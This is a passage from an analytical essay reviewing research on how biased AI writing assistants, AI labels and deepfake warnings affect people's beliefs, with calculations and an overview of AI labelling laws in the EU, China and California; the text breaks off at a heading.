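For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write with a similar assistant, then interviewed them as they watched a replay of their session. Writers usually begin by searching their memory for something to say, but the suggestions often appeared before participants had finished searching, and they switched to checking whether they agreed with the suggestions. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence."

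Many participants accepted suggestions that they broadly agreed with, or that didn't contradict what they had planned to say. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Checking whether each suggestion is true does not reveal this bias, because the bias lies in which true points the assistant offers. The participants also felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. People who feel in control have little reason to think that a warning about influence applies to them.

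Language models can bias people's writing without anyone intending it. The Next Web (2026) reports on research from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute in which language models rewrote people's posts on contested topics. The models shifted the positions expressed in the posts even when the researchers told them to keep the original meaning. Different models leaned the same way, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty. An intent disclosure would have nothing to reveal here, because nobody told the models to persuade anyone.

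### A warning before writing and a debriefing after it

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues used two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, to test whether telling people about an AI writing assistant's bias reduces its influence. Dolan describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026).

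In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, but had no autocomplete. Everyone then gave their opinion of standardised tests in a survey that also asked about unrelated topics, to disguise its purpose.

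People who had used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. Writing with the suggestions seems to increase it. But the two groups also encountered the arguments differently, since a list is easy to skim once and autocomplete repeatedly interrupts the writer.

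The second experiment had 1,097 participants and included the notices. The researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, then had each person write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made the suggestions, which leaned left or right depending on the topic. People who saw the suggestions shifted their attitudes towards the position the suggestions favoured, while those who wrote unaided did not.

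Some participants read a warning about the assistant's bias before writing, and others received a debriefing immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

How much this result rules out depends on the experiment's precision. Suppose the participants were split equally between four groups (no assistant, assistant only, assistant with warning, assistant with debriefing) and changes in attitude had a standard deviation of one point. The 95% interval for the difference between warned and unwarned writers would extend about 0.17 points either side of the estimate. If the assistant alone shifted attitudes by half a point, as in the first experiment, finding no difference would rule out the warning reducing that shift by more than about a third. If it shifted them by only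 a quarter of a point, the warning could have removed up to two thirds of the shift without the researchers detecting it. On these assumptions, the result would count against the warning halving the influence only if the assistant alone shifted attitudes by more than about a third of a point.

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues had expected the warning to work, because most people in their first experiment had not recognised the bias. It probably failed partly because people saw little in the suggestions to confirm the warning. Most people who saw biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced. Unlike a chatbot that openly argues for one side, autocomplete just finishes sentences the writer began, and its slant becomes visible only over many suggestions.

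Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify why writing changes attitudes, and mentioned three possible explanations. People may change their opinion to match what they have written because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from what they wrote, as they would infer someone else's (self-perception). Or the arguments for one side may come to mind more easily afterwards (biased scanning).

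The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If people infer their views from their own essay, telling them that the AI steered the essay might help. If the AI instead makes some arguments come to mind more easily, a notice that doesn't supply the missing arguments can do little.

### What an authorship log leaves out

A program could show writers exactly what the AI contributed instead of warning them in general terms. Several programs already record which words in a document came from an AI. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) lists Grammarly Authorship, DraftMarks and HaLLMark as examples. According to *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023), highlighting the AI's contributions encouraged writers to evaluate its help from the start. It should also help them comply with publishers' rules on AI use.

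But a record of which words the AI wrote does not measure its influence. In the experiment on standardised tests, about 30% of the participants with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested text. Their attitudes shifted too, even though a log of their essays would have shown no AI text.

Those people chose not to accept any suggestions, so they may have differed from the unaided writers from the start, but this probably doesn't explain their shift. In the earlier study by Jakesch and colleagues, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted none were more opposed to standardised tests than average, which would make the AI look less persuasive among them.

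Bhat and colleagues found a similar pattern in the records of 1,291 people from the 2023 experiment. People who saw suggestions on a topic, such as mental health, were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for the suggested text they had accepted. Part of this link may exist because people's writing shaped the suggestions. The model continued whatever the writer had begun, so a writer who had already mentioned mental health would see more suggestions about it.

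The resident's letter shows how a log can miss an idea that came from a suggestion. She ignores the suggestion about patients but then writes, in her own words, about taking her mother to hospital appointments. The log records every word as hers. It would be more informative if it also stored the suggestions she saw and rejected, as the researchers' own records did. Even then, it would not show whether she would have thought of the hospital without the suggestion.

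No published experiment seems to have tested whether seeing an authorship log changes writers' own views. The nearest evidence comes from interviews by Bhat and colleagues, in which participants watched replays that highlighted the AI text they had accepted. One participant saw that the essay had moved away from an originally neutral stance but said, "I was fine with it". The participant who had planned to write about the benefits of social media said that the problems the AI had raised were real. The researchers did not ask for participants' opinions again after the replay, and a few interviews cannot show how common such reactions are. But they suggest that writers may look at the AI's contributions in a log and still agree with them.

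Williams-Ceci wonders whether a notice has to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends a similar approach, making AI text look different from the writer's own until she deliberately accepts it. This shows her the source of the text when she decides whether to use it, although in the paper's system accepted text then looks like the rest of the document. The assistant in the 2023 experiment also displayed its suggestions in grey, but people's opinions still shifted. A writer can know which words come from an AI without knowing which way they are biased, so a notice beside each suggestion would probably have to say what the AI has left out.

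### Forgetting which ideas came from the AI

Without a log, people have to rely on memory, which is particularly poor when they develop an AI's idea in their own words. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the sea. Each person produced 40 ideas, each a few words long, then wrote a sentence about each. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When they used it for an idea, they had to copy its text instead of typing their own.

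About a week later, the researchers showed people their sentences again. They asked anyone who remembered working on a solution whether the idea had come with or without AI help, and then asked the same about the sentence.

| How the solution came about | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92% | 92% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 38% | 79% |
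| Own idea, AI sentence | 64% | 80% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 79% | 89% |

When people had taken an idea from the chatbot and written the sentence themselves, they credited the idea to themselves 62% of the time, so they were less accurate than if they had guessed at random. Their average confidence in their answers was still 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything alone. In these mixed cases, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

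The wording probably misled participants. More than half said they judged where something came from by features such as tone, grammar or length, so a sentence in their own style would suggest that the idea was also theirs.

The task made remembering harder than it often is in real life. People alternated between working alone and working with the chatbot, on 40 ideas they had no reason to care about. A resident might well remember the one argument that changed her mind about a bus lane. Zindulka and colleagues also measured only memory, so their results do not show that people who forget an idea's source are more influenced by the idea.

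Still, the result helps explain why a late notice may achieve little. A resident who learns a week later that her email program favoured the bus lane would have to work out which of her reasons came from it. If she remembers as badly as these participants did, she will think she came up with most of the AI's ideas that she put into her own words, and see no need to reconsider them.

Poor memory is also a problem for rules that require authors to declare their use of AI. Zindulka and colleagues point out that courts and journals may ask for this months after the writing. An honest author could then confidently give a wrong answer. A log would be useful here, even though it doesn't measure influence.

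### Beliefs that outlive a debriefing

People can hold on to a belief even when they know where it came from and that its source was worthless. The psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed this in 1975. They asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones, then gave them false scores, telling some that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. The researchers then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and at random.

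People who received a high score still thought they were better at the task than people who received a low one. In a second experiment, observers watched both the test and the debriefing, and their impressions of the test-taker also persisted after the explanation.

The likely reason is that people explain a result to themselves as soon as they hear it. A woman with a high score might think that reading many novels has made her sensitive to how people write. The debriefing discredits the score, but she still reads novels, which still seems like a reason to think she is good at the task. In 1980 Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross found something similar with two invented case histories about whether people who take risks make better firefighters. Participants' beliefs persisted after they learned that the cases were fictitious, and the results suggested that this was partly because they had come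 up with explanations.

Ross and his co-authors also tried a fuller version, which they called process debriefing. The researchers told participants that the scores were false, and also explained how an impression can outlast the evidence for it and why this might be happening to them. This generally removed people's mistaken views of their own ability.

Essay writing may produce the same kind of persistence, because writers spend several minutes finding reasons for what they are saying. The debriefing in the autocomplete experiment told participants that the AI had been biased, but they still had those reasons. Nobody seems to have tried a process debriefing on people who have written with a biased assistant. Such a debriefing might explain that some of the arguments they remember best came from the AI's suggestions, and that these will still feel like their own.

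The comparison with the false scores is imperfect. A random score is no evidence of ability, so people should have disregarded it completely, but a biased assistant can still suggest a good argument. Someone who learns that the assistant favoured standardised tests, and still finds one of its points convincing, has not necessarily made a mistake, but she lacks the other side's arguments. A debriefing that supplied them would let her weigh both sides, which she can't do if she is told only that the AI was biased.

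Late notices have also had limited effects outside writing. Most e-book buyers who had initially kept their book did not give it up after learning that the chatbot had promoted it for a sponsor.

### Warnings about a fallible medical assistant

Warnings have worked better where people can check an AI's suggestions one at a time. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute at the University of Deusto in Bilbao tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). They asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples containing dark and light cells. Some learned that a majority of dark cells meant the patient had the disease, and others learned the opposite rule.

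A simulated AI displayed its diagnosis above each picture. It was right about 50 of the 60 samples but wrong about the other ten, in which 40% of the cells were dark. In the first experiment, people with the AI misclassified 2.2 of these ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for people working alone. In a later experiment, people kept making the AI's error after the researchers switched the AI off.

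In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) then tested different notices. In their first new experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. In the next two experiments, some people instead read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The table shows people's error rates on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

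| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

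In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group made the fewest errors, though it differed significantly from the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either other group, so the evidence that one wording works better than the other is weak.

The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment but not in the third. Across both experiments combined, it reduced errors by about 9 percentage points while the AI was on, with a rough interval from 1 to 16. People without AI help made few errors, so the AI caused almost all the errors in the unwarned groups. The warning therefore removed roughly a third of the AI's influence. In the third experiment, warned people were still eight times as likely to make the AI's mistake as people who worked without the AI.

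Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning kept people from carrying the AI's error into their later decisions. After the AI was turned off, unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while warned people did not. But the difference between warned and unwarned people was not significant. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, warned people's errors were 9 points lower, with an interval from about zero to 18. The warning probably helped, but this experiment alone does not establish that. The second experiment supports the conclusion more strongly.

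The warnings did not make people worse at using good advice. In the first experiment, all three groups did about equally well on samples that the AI had classified correctly. This is encouraging because warnings about chatbots can lead people to reject accurate information. But the task was so easy that people could ignore the AI and still get nearly everything right. Warnings might hurt performance more on a task that people cannot do well alone.

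Much of the contrast with autocomplete probably comes from how easily a warned person can check the AI's suggestion. In the tissue task, a warned person can look at the sample again and see whether it has more dark or light cells. A warned writer can reread a suggestion about standardised tests, find nothing false in it, and still not know whether the AI left out better arguments on the other side.

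Being able to check an AI's recommendations helps only if people do it. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned participants who used the AI said afterwards that they had detected errors in its recommendations, and on average they estimated its error rate quite accurately. Yet they still followed it in about a third of the cases where it was wrong. A warning would have told most of them little that they did not find out for themselves.

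In the Deusto experiments, the researchers also showed people five pictures after switching the AI off that had equal numbers of dark and light cells, a case the rule did not cover. In the second experiment, people who had read the warning classified 59% of these pictures in line with the AI's earlier bias, compared with 66% for those who had not, but the difference was not significant. There was no significant difference on such pictures in the first experiment either. These pictures are the part of the task most like an essay question, because people could not find the right answer by looking at them.

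## AI labels on images, video and news

In the tissue experiments, people could check the AI's answer by looking at the picture again, but that helps much less when the picture itself may be fake.

Suppose someone posts a photograph of an ambulance stuck behind cars on the hospital road. Before seeing it, a resident thought there was a 20% chance that this had happened last week, which is odds of 1 to 4. She also thinks such a photograph is nine times as likely to appear if it happened as if it didn't. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies her odds by nine, giving 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. If she then learns that an AI made the image, the multiplier drops to one and her estimate should return to 20%, because anyone could have generated the image whether or not an ambulance got stuck.

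An AI label reduces the influence of a written argument, such as the policy messages Gallegos and colleagues tested, less than it reduces the influence of images, video or news, because readers can still weigh the argument's reasons.

The resident shouldn't go far below 20% either. The label shows that the image is no evidence, but it doesn't show that the ambulance got through. She might go a little lower if she thinks anyone with a real photograph would have used it. After seeing the label, she could therefore err by staying well above 20% because the fake still influences her, or by dropping well below it because she takes "AI-generated" to mean "false".

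### How far labels lower belief in fake images

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some people also saw a small banner below the image. Everyone said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, then rated how much they believed the post's claims.

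Labels lowered belief by a small amount, 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen person who saw a label would believe the post less than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 57% of the time. If labels had no effect, that would happen 50% of the time.

The size of the effect depended on the label's wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. A label citing fact-checkers lowered it by 0.23, which was not significantly different from the effect of "AI-generated". In the second experiment, a label stating both that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. People seem to treat "AI-generated" as a hint that a post is false, but a weaker one than wording that mentions deception.

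The "AI-generated" label made no significant difference to whether people said they would share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. Labels with other wordings worked somewhat better, particularly in the first experiment. People share posts because they find them funny or agree with them, so believing a post less need not make them less likely to share it. The experiments also measured stated intentions, which may differ from what people do.

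It isn't possible to work out what share of the images' influence the labels removed, because nobody read the claim without an image. Some participants said they missed the banner at first, so the banner probably had a larger effect on people who noticed it.

AI labels don't always reduce belief. *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found that labels on political images made people less likely to think a human had made them, but had no effect on how true people thought the images were or whether they intended to engage with them.

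### Judging guilt from a video known to be fake

A more direct test compares people who saw a fake with people who never received its message. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Carter was fictional, and the researchers had used AI to swap one actor's face for another's. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

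People saw the warning before the video, so they could disregard what it showed. The specific warning read "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The general warning was only that deepfakes exist. Both came with a short explanation of the term "deepfake". Afterwards, people rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The table gives the results of the second experiment.

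| What people saw | Average guilt rating | Thought him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real recording, no warning | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real recording, general warning | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real recording, with a false warning that it was a deepfake | 1.29 | 65.8% |

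Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points, so the warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's influence. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, and the interval around the 0.91 points is wide enough that the true share removed could be anywhere from a third to nine tenths. Even so, a warning that removes roughly half of a video's influence compares well with most of the notices described so far. Clark and Lewandowsky put more emphasis on the influence that remained.

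Disbelief in the warning explains only some of the influence the video still had. In the first experiment, 69% of the people who got the specific warning before the deepfake thought afterwards that the video was fake. The figure was 82% in the second experiment and 60% in the third, where the video showed a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. About half of the people who had read a warning and accepted that the video was fake still concluded that the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason (54%, 45% and 50% in the three experiments).

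Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for information that keeps shaping people's judgement after they know it is false. It resembles the way people kept believing they were good at spotting real suicide notes after learning that their scores were invented. One explanation is that a correction leaves part of the story unexplained. If a witness names the driver in a hit-and-run and then turns out to be fake, people no longer know who was driving, and they dislike an incomplete story enough to keep using the only name they have.

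*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments on almost exactly that case, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read a report of a hit-and-run, and most then saw a deepfake of a woman accusing a local politician of being the driver. The warning was that the video was probably a deepfake and its content "likely to be false". It made people much less sure of the politician's guilt, but they were still surer of it than a control group who had seen no video.

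In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. With both the warning and the negative introduction, the video still had about half the effect it had with neither. If the unfinished-story explanation is right, naming the real driver should work better than discrediting the fake witness further, but Spearing and colleagues did not test this.

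These experiments may overstate the problem. The characters were invented, so participants had to judge a fictional man by a video that was fake within the story. Some may have called him guilty in the way that viewers call a film character guilty while knowing an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. They also excluded anyone who couldn't say where Carter had hidden the money, which may have removed people who stopped listening once they read the warning.

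PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes similar evidence from outside this set-up. Audiences in the United States and the Netherlands mostly recognized political deepfakes as fake, but the videos still harmed the politicians' reputations. An impression of someone may be particularly hard to undo because people do not hold it as a claim they can reject.

### True posts lose credibility too

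Readers can also make the opposite mistake and disbelieve a true claim because the picture beside it is labeled as AI-generated. Suppose the council announces that the bus lane will open in May and illustrates the post with an AI-generated view of the finished street. The image isn't evidence for the date, so a label on it should not make readers doubt the date.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also made people believe the posts less and be less willing to share them, even when the claims were true.

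*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States, also found that labeling an AI-generated image lowered belief in both false and true claims. In early 2025, the researchers had trouble finding true posts with AI images, so they took false ones and rewrote the captions to make them true. Labels will lower belief in more true content if newspapers and public bodies use more AI illustrations.

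*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), an earlier study of news headlines, suggests why people react this way. Its two experiments included 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, each person rated either the accuracy of 16 headlines or their willingness to share them. Half of the headlines were true. ChatGPT had rewritten some of them, and the rest were the human originals.

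Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while labelling it "false" lowered them by 9.33. The AI label lowered ratings whether the headline was true or false, and whether an AI or a person had written it. By the standard Guay and colleagues recommend, a label that lowers belief in true and false headlines alike doesn't help people tell them apart. The drop also had little to do with quality, because people who saw no labels rated the AI-written headlines as slightly more accurate than the human-written ones.

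The second experiment gave some people a definition of "AI-generated". The label made people sceptical when the definition said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and also when they got no definition. It did not make them sceptical when the definition said that AI had only polished the style or written a first draft. Without a definition, readers apparently assume the most extreme meaning, which a more exact label could correct. A label such as "AI tidied the wording of this report" would probably do little to reduce belief in a true report.

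A label can reduce the influence of content more when it wrongly describes true content as fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, telling people that the genuine recording was a deepfake lowered Carter's guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29. The equivalent drop in the third experiment, from 2.00 to 1.56, was not significant. A politician caught on a real recording could exploit such an effect by calling the recording fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

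Lower ratings do not always lead to fewer readers. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, had 2,870 British adults read a real article about protests in California. The article carried either the original agency photograph or a close AI copy, with or without a line stating the image's source. With the uncredited photograph, 36.5% signed up for the outlet's newsletter, compared with 37.0% to 39.3% in the other three groups, so neither the AI image nor its label reduced sign-ups.

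People who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the newsletter, even when the image was the real photograph. But the researchers could not assign beliefs at random, so the belief may not have caused the difference. For example, people who distrust the press may be more likely to suspect that a photograph is AI-generated and also more likely to refuse a newsletter.

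### An experiment in which labels helped misinformation

For *Visible sources and invisible risks*, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Lin and Zhang (2026) recruited 433 people in China through an online panel in spring 2024. They showed each person eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, all written by GPT-4 in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. The software randomly added a line of red text warning that "the content was detected as being generated by AI".

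The label lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a 5-point scale, in line with the other studies, but raised the credibility of the misleading ones. Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made people think of machines as objective, which helped posts that sounded factual. It may also have suggested coldness and a lack of human expertise, which hurt posts that relied on careful explanation. They add that the Chinese public is comparatively favourable to AI. The boost to misinformation was smaller among people with negative attitudes to AI, but only for the posts about food.

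A simpler explanation is that the label made people unsure, and unsure people choose answers nearer the middle of a scale. Lin and Zhang had used a pretest to pick accurate posts that scored above 3.5 and misleading ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Any notice that pulled ratings towards the midpoint would lower the ratings of accurate posts and raise those of misleading ones, even if nobody trusted AI more. Researchers could test this by including misinformation that people find convincing. If uncertainty is the cause, a label should lower its credibility.

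Lin and Zhang's result also comes from only eight short texts about two subjects, with one question about each. The study tested writing, which has no visual evidence for a label to discredit, and it measured credibility, not influence. The finding is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more posts and in more countries, but not yet a reason to expect labels on fake photographs to make people believe them. Wittenberg and colleagues found that every label they tried reduced belief.

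### What labels do to images that don't have one

If some images carry an AI label, people may assume the rest are genuine. This is called the implied authenticity effect, and it matters because no platform can label every synthetic image. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

*Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) compared the size of this effect with the labels' direct benefit. The researchers showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or altered images. For two thirds of the participants, three of the AI-generated or altered images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "misleading". Everyone rated whether the event in each picture had taken place, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale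 from 0 to 1.

An "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived authenticity of the image it was on by 0.091, or 0.27 standard deviations. A "misleading" label had about the same effect. Being in a group that saw labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019 (interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth of the size of the drop caused by an "AI-generated" label.

A fifth sounds minor, but a feed can contain many more unlabelled fakes than labelled ones. Let c be the share of synthetic images that carry a label, d the fall in belief for each labelled image, and s the rise for each unlabelled one. Then:

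change in average belief in synthetic images = (1 − c) × s − c × d

Labels raise belief in synthetic images overall when c is below s ÷ (s + d). With the German figures, this threshold is 0.019 ÷ 0.110, or 17%.

However, the estimate of 0.019 combines real and synthetic images. For unlabelled synthetic images alone, the rise was 0.011 and not statistically significant, which would put the break-even point at 11%. For a feed with 100 synthetic images, the table shows the total change in belief across those images under each estimate.

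| Images with a label | Fall on labelled images | Net change if s = 0.019 | Net change if s = 0.011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | −0.91 | +0.80 | +0.08 |
| 20 of 100 | −1.82 | −0.30 | −0.94 |
| 50 of 100 | −4.55 | −3.60 | −4.00 |

If only ten of the 100 images have labels, the other 90 gain at least as much belief as the ten lose. If 20 have labels, the labels do more good than harm.

The calculation assumes that all fakes are equally harmful and that people see each of them equally often. But someone who wants to deceive will try to avoid a label, so the unlabelled fakes are probably more harmful. If each unlabelled fake did twice as much harm as a labelled one that was believed equally, the break-even point would rise from 17% to 29%.

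The calculation also assumes that the spillover is as strong when labels are rare as when they are common. Pawelczyk and colleagues always labelled half of the synthetic images, so their data cannot confirm that assumption. If the spillover instead shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, it would be about 0.004 when a tenth of the synthetic images are labelled. Belief in the 90 unlabelled images would then rise by about 0.34 in total, while belief in the 10 labelled ones would fall by 0.91. In that case, labels would lower overall belief in synthetic images at any level of coverage.

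Which assumption is more accurate depends on what causes the spillover. If people react to the labels they have just seen, rare labels will do little harm, but if they react to knowing that the platform has a labelling system, the harm could persist even when the system catches almost nothing. An experiment could separate the two by telling everyone about the system and varying how many images it labels. Placing a real feed in the table also requires knowing how much platforms label in practice.

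Labels may also make people more suspicious of everything, which would counteract the spillover. In a follow-up experiment, Sanderson and colleagues found that labelled images had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled synthetic ones. They attributed this to two opposing effects of the labels, which implied that later unlabelled images were authentic but also made people more sceptical in general. Spearing and colleagues found a little of this scepticism too, as people who had read the deepfake warning also trusted the voiceover introducing the witness less.

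So far this counts only belief in fakes. In the German experiment, labels also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled real photographs by 0.024. On the lower estimate for synthetic images, labelling ten of every 100 fakes in a feed would leave average belief in fakes almost unchanged and slightly raise belief in real photographs, so people would get a little better at telling the two apart.

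Without labels, people can struggle to tell AI images from photographs. When Adena and colleagues asked people whether an uncredited agency photograph was AI-generated, 47.2% thought it was, about the same as for an unlabelled AI copy (45.8%). Naming the photographer and agency lowered the share for the photograph only to 42.9%.

But a real photograph can have a false caption. A picture of a queue of ambulances, for example, might come from another city or from ten years ago. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed people false claims illustrated with real photographs, and people found these claims more credible when the feed had AI labels than when it had none. They seem to have taken the missing label as a sign that the story was true, when at most it meant that the picture wasn't made by AI.

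## What labelling rules and provenance tools tell people, and whether they give false reassurance

How often people see an unlabelled fake depends on what the law makes companies disclose and how much of that information is still attached when the content reaches them. The main laws require companies to disclose that an AI was involved, and sometimes which one. They rarely require anyone to disclose who wanted the content or what it was for.

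### What the law requires in Europe, China and California

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know when they are interacting with one, and to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, must disclose that AI was used in deepfakes and in AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest.

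A provider doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission wants companies to read this exception narrowly. If they do, many chatbots will carry a label that gives users no new information, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The rule should matter more for phone calls, where people can easily mistake a machine for a person.

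AI-written text also needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. So a newspaper can print an AI-written article about the bus lane without a label if an editor has checked it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list "manipulation at scale" among the risks that these duties should reduce, but none of the duties covers a sponsor or a chatbot's instructions. Suppose a bus company commissions an advert and lets the agency decide whether to use AI. Under the guidelines, which are not binding, the agency would have to label a deepfake in the advert, but the bus company would have no duty under Article 50. Platforms that only distribute other people's content have none either.

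The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, explains how to comply with the rules on marking and labelling content and offers an optional EU icon for labels. A late amendment to the Act, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 24 July, gave companies more time. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), and companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

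China's labelling measures took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on AI content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored with the file). Platforms must check for the hidden label and add their own visible notice, whose wording depends on the evidence. The notice describes content as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform has merely detected signs of AI.

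California has moved away from visible labels at the point where content is made. Its AI Transparency Act originally required large AI companies to put a hidden record in images, video and audio, and to offer users the option of a visible label. The Act was due to start in January 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it until August. On 30 September 2026 the state enacted SB 1000, which removed the visible option with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the bill also extended the Act to every publicly available AI generator, however few users it has.

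The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, worried that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic (the implied authenticity effect). One campaign group objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for people to find out where content came from.

The hidden record must state the AI company's name, the system and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content, according to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026). The requirement excludes text, so it does not cover a persuasive chatbot's arguments.

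From January 2027, large platforms in California will have to show users when a provenance record identifies content as AI-generated or as captured by a camera. The text of a second bill, AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), bars platforms from knowingly stripping these records where technically feasible. Platforms can ignore any record that doesn't follow a widely adopted standard.

European law already requires more in political advertising. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, Regulation 2024/900 requires political adverts to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. If a campaign used personal data to choose its audience, the people who see the advert must also be told how it chose them. The regulation does not govern AI chatbots.

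| Rule | Applies since | AI involvement | Sponsor | Aim or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| California AI Transparency Act | August 2026 | Yes, for images, video and audio | No | No |
| EU Regulation 2024/900, on political adverts | October 2025 | No | Yes | Partly: that the advert is political, and how it was targeted |

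### How a provenance record works

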